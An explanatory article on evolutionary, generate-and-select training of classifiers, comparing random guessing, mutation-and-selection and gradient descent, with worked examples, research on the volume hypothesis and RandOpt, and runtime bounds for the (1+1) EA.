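# Generate-and-select training: how random variation and selection produce working classifiers

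## Training a classifier by making variants, scoring them and keeping the best

Generate-and-select training produces a classifier without anyone writing its rules. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A program makes many variants of a classifier more or less at random, measures how well each one does on examples that people have already labelled, keeps the best, makes altered copies of those, and repeats. Researchers first tried this in 1958, on short programs in machine code, and the methods that descend from such work are called evolutionary algorithms. Most classifiers now in use are trained by gradient descent instead, which calculates how to change a system rather than trying random changes.

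A small child can tell a picture of a bee from a picture of the numeral three, an example CGP Grey uses in the educational YouTube video *How Machines Learn* (2017; transcribed by VoiceTube). Writing instructions for a computer to do it is much harder. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) explain in their Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* that, to a computer, an image is a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. A picture of 800 by 600 points with three colour values at each point contains 1.44 million numbers, and all the pixels change when the camera moves. They also change with the lighting, background clutter, a leaf in front of the bee and the differences between bees, and a written rule would have to give the same answer in every case. In the 1980s, programmers wrote procedures for finding edges and corners, but they still needed a way to decide whether a set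 of edges was a bee.

Handwritten numerals are hard to define with rules. In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen considers the rule that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. Anyone who tries to make this rule precise has to decide how nearly closed the loop must be and how far the stroke may lean, and soon has many exceptions to handle.

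We can get around this by collecting labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels, here photographs paired with "bee" or "three". The person who supplies the label only has to recognise the bee, not explain how. A computer can then use the examples to score any classifier, for instance by counting the pictures it labels correctly. Many methods instead use a loss, a measure of error that training tries to lower. A loss can be more detailed than a count of correct answers because it can also reflect how confident the classifier was in a wrong answer.

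The variants may be programs or circuits, but often they are neural networks. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. In the simplest kind, the threshold unit, the output is 1 if the sum exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. Nielsen gives the example of deciding whether to go to a cheese festival, with a weight of 6 for good weather and 2 each for willing company and nearby public transport. With the threshold at 5, the decision depends only on the weather. With the threshold at 3, company and transport together are also enough. Changing the threshold changes the unit's behaviour without changing its wiring. A list of numbers can therefore represent a classifier, and changing the numbers is a way to make new ones.

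### The loop and what people put into it

*What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, a chapter from a textbook by Eiben and Smith, gives a general scheme that covers nearly all versions of the procedure. In slightly simplified form:

```
generate a population of random variants
score each variant on the labelled examples
repeat until a score is high enough or time runs out:
    select the better variants as parents
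    vary copies of the parents
    score the new variants
    select which variants form the next population
return the best variant
```

The population is the set of variants held at one time, and each pass through the loop is a generation. The "vary" step uses mutation (a random change to a copy of one variant), crossover (combining parts of two variants), or both. Many versions give weak variants a small chance of becoming parents, because a search that selects only the highest-scoring variants can get stuck on a mediocre solution.

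The loop itself is general, so people specify the task through choices they make before it runs. Four of these choices matter most. The first is the encoding, the form in which a variant is written down and changed, such as a bit string, a program or a list of weights. The search can only find classifiers that the encoding can express. People must also gather and label the examples, define the score, and write the rule for making changes. This rule must suit the encoding. For example, flipping a 0 to a 1 works on a bit string but makes no sense on a tree-shaped program. Selection uses only the scores, so the same selection code works for any encoding.

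Such a classifier arises "without explicit programming" in the sense that people program the search and specify the goal but don't write the rule that connects inputs to labels. Textbooks credit Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, with defining machine learning as giving computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed". According to the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel*, that sentence is a paraphrase and does not appear in the 1959 paper that people cite for it, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. In that paper, Samuel made the more modest claim that learning from experience should eventually remove the need for much of the "detailed programming effort".

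The checkers program is a good example of how much people still decide. It learned by adjusting the coefficients of a formula for judging board positions, not by breeding variants. Samuel gave it the rules of the game, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of quantities that might matter, and within 8 or 10 hours of machine time it could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. But Samuel decided by hand that having more pieces than the opponent counts as good. If that sign were reversed, according to the paper, the program would play "give-away" checkers and get steadily better at losing its pieces. A search by selection likewise improves whatever the score rewards.

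### One generation by hand

As a small example of the loop, suppose two numbers describe each picture, the amount of yellow and the amount of white, each on a scale from 0 to 5. The four labelled examples are two bees, at (4, 1) and (3, 2), and two threes, at (2, 3) and (1, 4). The classifier is a single threshold unit with two weights. It multiplies yellow by the first weight and white by the second, adds the products, and outputs "bee" if the sum is above zero and "three" otherwise. Its score is the number of examples it classifies correctly.

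The starting variant has weights (−1, −1). Every sum is −5, so it answers "three" for every picture and scores 2. We then make three copies and add a random whole number between −2 and 2 to each weight. In this example, the draws produce (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (−1, −2). The table gives the sum for each picture and whether the answer is right.

| Weights | Bee (4, 1) | Bee (3, 2) | Three (2, 3) | Three (1, 4) | Score |
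|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (−1, −1) | −5, wrong | −5, wrong | −5, right | −5, right | 2 |
| Mutant (1, −2) | 2, right | −1, wrong | −4, right | −7, right | 3 |
| Mutant (−2, 1) | −7, wrong | −4, wrong | −1, right | 2, wrong | 1 |
| Mutant (−1, −2) | −6, wrong | −7, wrong | −8, right | −9, right | 2 |

If only the best variant, (1, −2), survives, the next generation consists of altered copies of it. One possible alteration adds 1 to the second weight, which gives (1, −1). The sums are then 3, 1, −1 and −3, and all four answers are right.

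The draws were random, and no step used the fact that bees are yellow. One draw made the classifier worse, and another didn't change its score. The classifier improved because the procedure discarded (−2, 1) and built the next generation from (1, −2), so that generation inherited its positive weight on yellow.

A working classifier must generalise, meaning it must perform well on examples that played no part in training or selection, and a score of four out of four on these pictures doesn't show that it will. Li and colleagues describe a classifier that stores every training picture and gives any new picture the label of the most similar stored one. It is always perfect on the stored pictures, because each is its own closest match, but this doesn't show how well it will do on others. The usual precaution is to divide the examples into a selection set, used to choose among variants (as the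 four pictures above were), and a held-out set, used only to measure the variant that won. The lecture's advice to students is to run on the held-out data once, at the very end. If they went back and picked another variant because it did better there, the held-out set would have become part of the selection set.

### Guessing, evolving and following the gradient

In a 1962 essay quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'* (2021), Samuel described the general idea, which is to test automatically how well the current weights perform and "provide a mechanism for altering the weight assignment" so that performance improves. The results depend heavily on which mechanism is used.

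The crudest method is guess and check. The computer draws a complete set of weights at random and tests it. If the set fails, the computer discards it and draws another, carrying nothing over. The *Introduction* to *Neuroevolution* (2025), a textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, mentions this as the extreme case among ways of finding a network's weights. Guess and check works fine on the toy problem, where about one draw in sixteen gets all four pictures right if all directions for the pair of weights are equally likely.

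An evolutionary algorithm differs in that later variants inherit from earlier ones. The *Introduction* describes a typical version, which scores 100 random sets of weights, keeps the best 20, fills the other 80 places with new sets made from those 20 by crossover and mutation, and then scores again. The population can also be as small as one. *Cs231n Optimization Sgd*, a copy of notes from the Stanford course, has code that starts from 30,730 random weights and adds a tiny random change to all of them. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen, undoes it otherwise, and repeats this a thousand times. Both versions need only a score for each variant, not the reason it scored badly or which weight was at fault, so the method can work on programs and circuits as readily as on networks. *The Basics*, the next chapter of *Neuroevolution*, describes this requirement as a way to evaluate "goodness".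 The drawback is that the computer also has to score the many variants that are no improvement.

Gradient descent keeps a single network and works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This needs a loss that changes smoothly, and the threshold unit does not provide one: moving the starting weights from (−1, −1) to (−0.99, −1) alters none of the four answers, so the score gives no hint of which way to go. The standard remedy, which Nielsen sets out, is to replace the jump from 0 to 1 by a smooth curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum. One can then read the output as the probability of "bee", and take as the loss the sum, over the four pictures, of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. At (−1, −1) the slope of this loss is about −6.9 for the first weight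 and −2.9 for the second, so both weights should rise, the first by more. Subtracting a tenth of each slope gives roughly (−0.31, −0.71), and two more steps of the same kind give (0.51, −0.50), which labels all four pictures correctly. With two weights the slopes are easy to find by hand. In a large network the algorithm that finds them is backpropagation, which computes all of them in one backward pass from the output to the inputs. (The line between the methods is not perfectly sharp, since some evolutionary algorithms use the scores of random changes to estimate the same slopes.)

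Gradient descent also produced the best-known neural networks of recent years, the language models behind chatbots. Developers pretrain a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. They or others can then adapt the pretrained model to particular tasks, such as labelling text, without starting from random weights.

### Grey's video and its footnote

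Many people probably first came to understand machine learning through Grey's video, which presents it as a process of selection. In the video, a "builder bot" wires up "student bots" almost at random, and a "teacher bot" tests them on photographs of bees and threes. The teacher can't tell the two apart either, but it has an answer key from a human. The builder keeps the students that did best, recycles the rest and makes altered copies of the survivors. In VoiceTube's transcript, Grey says that this "in theory shouldn't work, but in practice, it does", and he credits discarding the failures and using thousands of students, a million questions and as many rounds as necessary. His remark about theory is more a joke than a claim. Discarding failures helps because the copies keep most of what made their parents succeed, as (1, −1) kept the positive weight on yellow.

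Grey also says that nobody, not even the human overseer, can understand how the winning student works. A commenter in *May the bots have mercy on us all* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion thread about the video, called this an exaggeration, arguing that experts may not know why each weight has its value but do understand at an abstract level what the algorithms are doing. That seems right about the training procedure, which is simple enough to run on paper. Grey's point was mostly about the finished student, and the commenter largely agreed with that.

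Grey makes the more important correction in a short companion video, *How Machines Really Learn*, labelled a footnote. Grey says there that the main video shows a "genetic breeding model" because it is simpler to explain, and that the methods then in fashion were deep learning and related neural networks. In VoiceTube's transcript of the footnote, a single student replaces the warehouse of students. The student has a dial for the strength of each connection in its head, and after each photograph a "dial adjustment bot" turns the dials to bring the answer closer to the right one. This is a fair sketch of gradient descent, which is still how most image classifiers and language models get their weights. Grey also suspected that genetic models would see a resurgence as computing power grew.

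## How far random guessing alone can go

Guess and check draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the examples. It uses selection without inheritance, because no guess builds on an earlier one. It is a useful baseline for evolutionary and gradient methods, which can add little where guessing already finds good classifiers. Guessing from scratch works only on very small problems, but guessing near the weights of a large pretrained model works surprisingly well, and researchers disagree about why.

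### The cost of a guess

Suppose a share p of all settings fits the examples, counting each setting in proportion to how likely the computer is to draw it. Every draw then succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. Write E for the expected number of draws. The computer always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started, so

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

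In the toy problem with the bees and threes, about one setting in sixteen labels all four pictures correctly, so guessing takes about sixteen draws on average to find one. About 36% of the time, it takes more than sixteen.

How far random guessing can go depends on how fast p shrinks as the number of examples grows. A simple benchmark is a classifier that tosses a coin for each picture. With two classes, it gets any one label right with probability 1/2 and all n labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ. The table applies this to a computer that makes a billion guesses per second.

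| Examples | Share of random labellings that fit | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about a millisecond |
| 100 | 1 in 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

Each extra example doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more. A random labelling that happened to match a hundred known labels would also be useless on new pictures, where its answers would still be random and right about half the time.

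A neural network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so they are not independent like coin tosses. Similar pictures tend to get the same label, and the share of networks that fit the known examples can be well above or below 1/2ⁿ. The toy problem's one in sixteen is close to 1/2⁴ only by coincidence. For the same reason, a network that fits the known examples might also do well on others.

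### Do guessed networks generalise?

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. There was good reason to expect failure, because their version of LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, had more than 10,000 weights, far more than it needed to label a few dozen pictures. In their slides about the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they note that such a network can get every training picture right and still misclassify 10,000 test pictures. Weight settings like this exist, but trained networks mostly avoid them.

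Many researchers credit gradient descent for this. In their view it has an "implicit bias", meaning that of all the settings that fit, it tends to reach ones that generalise, although the training examples alone don't favour them. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis instead. To state it exactly, draw the weights W from some fixed distribution and look only at the draws that make no training errors. Their average error on new examples is

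E[test error(W) | training error(W) = 0].

According to the volume hypothesis, this average is low because, among the settings that fit, the ones that generalise occupy far more of weight space than the ones that don't. Gradient descent would then generalise mainly because it is more likely to land in a large region than in a small one, and guess and check should generalise about as well. The hypothesis is only about proportions among the settings that fit, so it can be true even if those settings are too rare for anyone to find by guessing.

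The team took pairs of classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used between 2 and 32 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept a network if it labelled all the training pictures correctly. The guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They also did much better than linear classifiers.

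The team compared guessed and trained networks only when they had a similar loss. According to the slides, SGD would otherwise have come out far ahead, because most guessed networks that fit have a higher loss. That seems like a large concession, since reaching a low loss is the main purpose of gradient descent. For larger training sets, the team had to switch to searches that keep improving the best setting so far. They acknowledge in the slides that those results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

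Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the work and found two problems with it. One was that the starting weights ranged from −1 to 1, which is large for LeNet and produces large output scores. Once such a network labels a picture correctly, its loss on that picture and the slope of that loss are both close to zero, so SGD practically stops once it has fitted the examples. This doesn't affect guess and check, because in these networks multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number rescales the output scores without changing which is larger.

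Peleg and Hein used SGD and random guessing to collect 2,000 LeNets each, all of which fitted the same 16 pictures of zeros and sevens. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test pictures and guessing averaged 82.8%. With starting weights scaled to the size of each layer, as is standard practice, SGD rose to 96.3% and guessing stayed about the same, so guessed networks made more than four times as many mistakes as those trained with SGD. Guessed networks still scored far above the 50% or so expected by chance, so the structure of the network accounts for a good part of generalisation, but not all of it.

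The other problem was the way of comparing losses. Scaling up the weights of a network that already fits lowers its loss without changing its answers, so a fair comparison has to cancel out scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein divided it by the steepest observed response of the output to a change in the picture, which better indicates how far a picture lies from the boundary between the classes. Among guessed networks with equal loss, wider ones (with more units per layer) are more accurate by Chiang and colleagues' measure but less accurate by Peleg and Hein's.

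Peleg and Hein therefore based their main results on plain test accuracy. Width made almost no difference to guessed networks, while it clearly helped SGD. Nor did it change the share of random networks that fit, which they estimated by dividing the number of networks they kept by the number they drew. So the benefit of width seems to come from gradient descent. Depth, the number of layers, had a different effect. Guessed networks got worse as depth grew, SGD got worse or stayed level, and a smaller share of random networks fitted at all. Here the structure of the network was to blame, at least with so few examples. (With plenty of data, deep networks generalise very well, and Peleg and Hein don't claim otherwise.)

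When SGD started from guessed networks that already fit the training data perfectly, it almost always moved on to a network that did better on the test images. This would be hard to reconcile with the volume hypothesis in its plain form, because the networks that generalize well must then be a small part of those that fit.

All these experiments stop at a few dozen examples, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. Some researchers therefore measure volume without guessing. They start from a trained network, check how far they can move the weights in random directions before its behaviour changes, and use those distances to calculate the size of the region around it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports smaller regions around networks that had overfitted (learned their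 training examples but generalised badly), as the volume hypothesis predicts. Scherlis and Belrose think a very strong version of the hypothesis, in which training amounts to fair sampling from all the low-loss settings, is probably false for real networks. The version they endorse compares only the total sizes of separate low-loss regions.

In their best-known estimate, the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost identically to Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The chance of drawing any good language model is higher, because other networks could be just as good while behaving differently. But it would have to be higher by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude before guessing became practical.

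The amount of data may also matter. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured volumes with different amounts of training data and found settings that generalise well but occupy so little space that training is unlikely to reach them. These regions became relatively large with more data, so results from 16 or 32 pictures may not carry over to ordinary training sets. The evidence remains mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (ICML 2026) describes the recent experiments as seemingly contradictory, because random sampling generalised poorly while density estimates borrowed from molecular dynamics supported the hypothesis.

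### What theory adds about width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander and colleagues (2025) studied guess and check in matrix factorisation, a setting simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover a table of numbers from partial information. Suppose the top row is 2 and 4, and the bottom row is 3 and an unknown number. If the rows are multiples of each other (the table has "rank one"), the unknown number must be 6.

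The "network" here is a product of several matrices whose entries are the weights. Its depth is the number of matrices, and its width is the size of the inner ones. Guess and check draws all the weights at random, repeating until the product matches the known numbers. It generalises if the product also matches the rest.

Generalisation under guess and check provably gets worse as width grows, and in the limit it is no better than that of a draw that ignores the known numbers. In a very wide product of two matrices, for example, each entry is the sum of many small random terms, and the entries come to behave like independent random numbers. A draw that happens to contain 2, 4 and 3 in the right places is then no more likely than any other to contain a 6 in the last one. Gradient descent can recover tables of this kind, so guessing is provably worse here.

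Greater depth, by contrast, improves generalisation. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others, so their product is close to rank one. Nearly all the draws that match the three known numbers will then have a value close to 6 in the remaining place.

These theorems rest on fairly strong assumptions. The weights come from independent random draws, the true table has low rank (rank one for the result about depth), and the known numbers are enough to determine it. Each theorem also lets either width or depth grow without limit while the other stays fixed. Both describe the draws that fit, but neither limits how many draws it takes to find one.

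In Peleg and Hein's experiments, the performance of guessed networks stayed level as width increased. The width result here goes somewhat further, since performance gets worse. The depth result is the opposite of theirs, but the two are compatible. Depth pushes products of random matrices towards rank one, which helps when the right answer has rank one, and there is no reason to think that this is true of telling zeros from sevens.

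### Guessing near pretrained weights

A computer can draw small random changes to a pretrained model that already works, instead of drawing complete sets of weights. Each guess starts from that model rather than from an earlier guess, so the procedure amounts to a single generation of mutation and selection.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how often such a change helps. They define the solution density as

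δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ is the list of pretrained weights, s is the score on some task, and ε is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In words, δ(m) is the chance that a random change raises the score by at least m. It plays the part of p in the earlier calculation, so finding such a change takes 1/δ(m) guesses on average.

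They measured density on Qwen2.5, a family of language models, with σ = 0.001, and found that it rose steadily with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, practically none of 500 random changes to the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) matched or beat the original score, but 64% did for the largest (32 billion). On Countdown, which asks for an expression that combines given numbers to equal a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. At the largest size, it therefore takes fewer than two guesses on average to find a model that does no worse than the original. Density falls as m rises, but it also increased with model size when the changed model had to beat the original.

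The changes that helped with one task tended to hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola concluded that a "thicket" of specialists surrounds a large pretrained model, whereas good settings are rare near a small or untrained model.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much smaller network that predicts the next value of a curve. When the network had been trained on many types of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 random changes gave a good fit. When the network had been trained only on straight lines, it already predicted them so well that random changes could not improve it. This suggests that variety in the training data matters, although they leave open whether it also explains the thickets around language models.

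Their method for using these specialists, RandOpt, is very short:

```
repeat N times:
    add random noise to all the pretrained weights
    score the changed model on 200 examples of the task
keep the K models with the highest scores
for each new question:
    collect an answer from each of the K models
    return the most common answer
```

In the main experiments, N was 5,000 and K was 50, so the search had to score a million answers. The guesses are independent, so a large enough cluster can test them all at once. On 200 processors, a run with N = 2,000 took 3.2 minutes.

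Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with three established methods, giving each the same amount of computation for training. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that use gradient descent to make a model more likely to give answers that earned a reward. Evolution strategies (ES) try random changes to the weights over many rounds and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. The table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights.

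| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 |
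| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |

RandOpt leads on the first five tasks, but the comparison favours it because it takes a vote among 50 answers to each question, while the other methods give one answer. When Gan and Isola let the others vote over 50 answers too, all three reached about 79% on Countdown. RandOpt did much worse with K = 1 than with K = 50. Voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer, though they could avoid most of the extra computation by training a single model on the 50 models' answers. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the single model scored 74.9% on GSM8K, against 76.4% for the vote and 58.8% for the original model.

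Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. In a test on GSM8K with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, RandOpt gained 19.0% of the questions by fixing the format of answers that were already right, and another 12.3% by changing wrong answers to right ones. GRPO's gains also came from both kinds of change.

These results don't show that guessing works from scratch. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to networks without pretraining, it stayed near zero at every model size. It also did not help GPT-2, a pretrained model with only 0.1 billion weights. They argue that once pretraining has produced a good enough model, almost any way of adapting it will work. They don't present RandOpt as a replacement for other training methods.

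### Similar gains from an unchanged model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) confirmed that RandOpt works but questioned whether it works because of specialists near the pretrained weights. They first added noise to only part of the network. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, adding noise to any single component of the first layer block recovered at least 85% of the gain from changing all the weights.

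Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and varied the model's token scores instead. To choose each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and in this experiment it picks the token with the highest score. For each variant, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added these numbers to the scores. One variant might slightly raise the score of "so" and slightly lower that of "thus", for example, and these changes stay the same throughout every answer. As in RandOpt, they then scored N variants, kept the best K and took a vote.

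They also tested plain sampling and voting, with no variants to select. The original model answers each question 50 times, choosing its tokens partly at random, and its most common answer counts as the final one. The next table gives their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which they obtained with Gan and Isola's released code and data. They used N = 5,000 and K = 50 for both kinds of noise.

| Task | Original | Noise in the weights | Noise in the output scores | Sampling and voting |
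|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| MBPP | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| ROCStories | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Adding noise to the weights and adding noise to the output scores work nearly equally well. The difference is clearly larger than chance only on USPTO, where noise in the weights does better. Across four models and seven tasks, the two were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 cases, and each was better in three of the other six. In a separate comparison on MATH-500, with N = 1,000, K = 50 and longer answers, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3% with noise in the output scores and to 74.7% with noise in the weights.

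The last column is perhaps the stronger evidence against the thicket explanation. Sampling and voting, without selecting anything, did as well as RandOpt on Countdown, OlympiadBench and MBPP, and achieved most of its gain on MATH-500. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for this baseline on Countdown, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% with the same model. Searching among the weights looks necessary only if the baseline is as weak as Gan and Isola reported.

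Selection also did little to improve the individual variants. On 200 held-out Countdown problems, variants with highly ranked changes to OLMo's weights averaged 69.7% and those with random changes averaged 69.4%, compared with 67.7% for the original model. The highly ranked variants had scored much higher on the problems used to select them, as selected winners usually do. Combining the variants' answers by vote raised the score to about 91%. If the variants make different mistakes but agree when they are right, the vote removes many of the mistakes.

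Selection matters more when the original model is weak. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, sampling and voting scored 24.9%, adding noise to the weights scored 33.2%, and adding noise to the output scores reached 40.4%. The most common answer is often wrong here, so removing unreliable variants before the vote helps. Removing them is possible only because each variant keeps the same noise from one question to the next. Ordinary sampling draws new noise for every token, so it has no lasting variants whose scores on the selection set could predict how they would do on later questions.

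Dufour and colleagues also explain why the two kinds of noise behave alike. Any small change to the weights also changes the output scores, and if it is small enough, its effect on the scores is roughly proportional to its size. At the noise level they used, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which changing OLMo's weights changed its choice of token.

Adding noise to the weights hardly helped image classifiers. The experiments used a simple classifier trained on top of DINOv3, a pretrained image network with 6.7 billion weights. They measured its accuracy on satellite photographs and on pictures of birds, in each case for the group of pictures on which it did worst. Noise in the network's weights improved accuracy by 1.0 percentage points on the satellite photographs and 0.3 on the birds, while noise in the class scores improved it by 6.2 and 5.0. Much of this second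 gain seems to be simple recalibration, because a fixed formula that makes the classifier predict each class about as often as it occurs gained 3.7 and 5.0 points without any guessing. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs where the test pictures resemble the training pictures, none of the methods made much difference.

Dufour and colleagues claim only that the observed gains don't require useful structure near the pretrained weights. They don't rule out such structure, and they allow that a more organised search of the same region might find something that random guesses miss. Their language experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, and they say that larger models may show effects that noise in the output scores cannot reproduce. Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion weights.

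## Why inherited small changes beat fresh guesses, and where they fail

Guess and check throws away a guess that gets 99 of 100 labels right, just as it does one that gets them all wrong. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the nearly correct guess and makes altered copies of it, so small gains add up over many generations. This is usually called cumulative selection.

Cumulative selection depends on four conditions. Variants must differ from one another, copies must resemble their parents, better variants must get higher scores, and some small changes must raise the score. A programmer can guarantee variation and inheritance by writing a suitable mutation rule. The programmer can less easily guarantee that some small changes will raise the score, because that depends on the task, the encoding and the measure of success.

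### A table of a hundred answers

Suppose a classifier is just a table of 100 yes-or-no answers, one for each of 100 examples. Its score is the number of answers that match a hidden key. As with the coin-tossing classifier, blind guessing needs 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average to match the whole key, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tries per second.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm has a population of one. Researchers call it the (1+1) EA, because each generation has one parent and one copy:

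```
fill in a table at random
repeat until the table is perfect:
    copy the table, flipping each answer with probability 1/100
    if the copy scores at least as high, it replaces the original
```

A copy has one flipped answer on average, though about 37% of copies have none and 26% have two or more. For a table of n answers, Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, give the expected number of tries as

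e·n·ln n − 1.89n + 1.36 ln n + 0.60,

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The error in this formula shrinks towards zero as n grows. For n = 100 it gives about 1,070 tries, which would take the same computer about a microsecond. The answer key makes no difference, because the algorithm treats yes and no alike. A table twice as long takes about 2,510 tries, whereas the number of blind guesses is multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰.

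The main term is easy to derive. Suppose s answers are still wrong. One way to improve is to flip one of them and leave everything else alone. For any particular wrong answer, this happens with probability

(1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 1/(en).

The chance of correcting exactly one of the s wrong answers in this way is therefore at least s/(en), and the expected wait is at most en/s tries. Because the score never falls, the whole search takes at most the sum of these waits:

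en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≤ en(1 + ln n).

Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, derives the same bound from a general theorem about processes whose speed is proportional to the distance left. He compares them to collecting coupons at random, where new ones turn up quickly at first and the last one takes longest. With 50 wrong answers left, the wait for an improvement is at most five or six tries. Fixing the last wrong answer takes about 270 tries, a quarter of the whole search.

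The answers don't have to count equally. Witt (2011), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA on Linear Functions*, proved that the main term, e·n·ln n, stays the same for any score that adds up a positive weight for each correct answer. This is a little surprising, because when one answer outweighs all the lighter ones combined, a copy that gets it right can replace its parent even if it gets dozens of others wrong.

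### Removing the conditions one at a time

If every copy is exact, the table keeps its starting score of about 50 forever.

If the mutation rate rises from 1/100 to 1/2, the copy inherits nothing from its parent. Each of its answers is a coin toss, so the algorithm just guesses at random and keeps the best guess so far. The best score is typically 66 after a thousand tries and 79 after a billion.

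Witt found that, for constant c, a mutation rate of c/n takes about (eᶜ/c)·n·ln n tries when n is large. This is smallest at c = 1, the rate practitioners usually recommend. Halving that rate increases the number of tries by about 21%, because more copies are identical to their parents. Doubling it increases the number by 36%, and five times the rate takes eleven times as many tries, because a copy that corrects one answer is likely to spoil others. If the rate grows faster than (ln n)/n, the number of tries grows faster than any power of n.

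Now suppose a perfect table scores 1 and every other table scores 0, so almost all variants score the same. According to Doerr's *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020), Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer showed in 1999 that the (1+1) EA then needs about 1.58 × 2ⁿ tries. This is worse than blind guessing, probably because about 37% of copies are identical to their parents and test nothing new. With a mutation rate of c/n, the share of identical copies is about e⁻ᶜ, so this explanation predicts a factor of 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) in place of 1.58. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) contains a simple proof that this factor is correct.

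The algorithm and the answer key are unchanged, so the increase from 1,070 tries to 2 × 10³⁰ comes entirely from giving no credit for partial success. Pass/fail scoring has also failed in practice, in work on evolving an electronic circuit to tell two tones apart.

### Plateaus, gaps and traps

A score landscape assigns a score to every possible variant and treats variants one mutation apart as neighbours. Here, neighbouring tables differ in one answer. When the score is the number of correct answers, every imperfect table has a higher-scoring neighbour, so the search can always climb. Other ways of scoring the same tables produce very different landscapes.

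| Score for a table of 100 answers | Expected tries for the (1+1) EA |
|---|---|
| Number correct | about 1,070 |
| Number correct before the first mistake | at most about 27,000 |
| Number correct, except that 98 or 99 correct scores 0 | about 2.7 million |
| Pass or fail | about 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Number wrong, except that a perfect table scores highest | about 10²⁰⁰ |

If the score counts only the correct answers before the first mistake, the next answer to correct is always the first wrong one. The chance of flipping it without changing any earlier answer is at least 1/(en) at every stage of the search. The search needs at most n such corrections, so Kötzing's bound is of order n².

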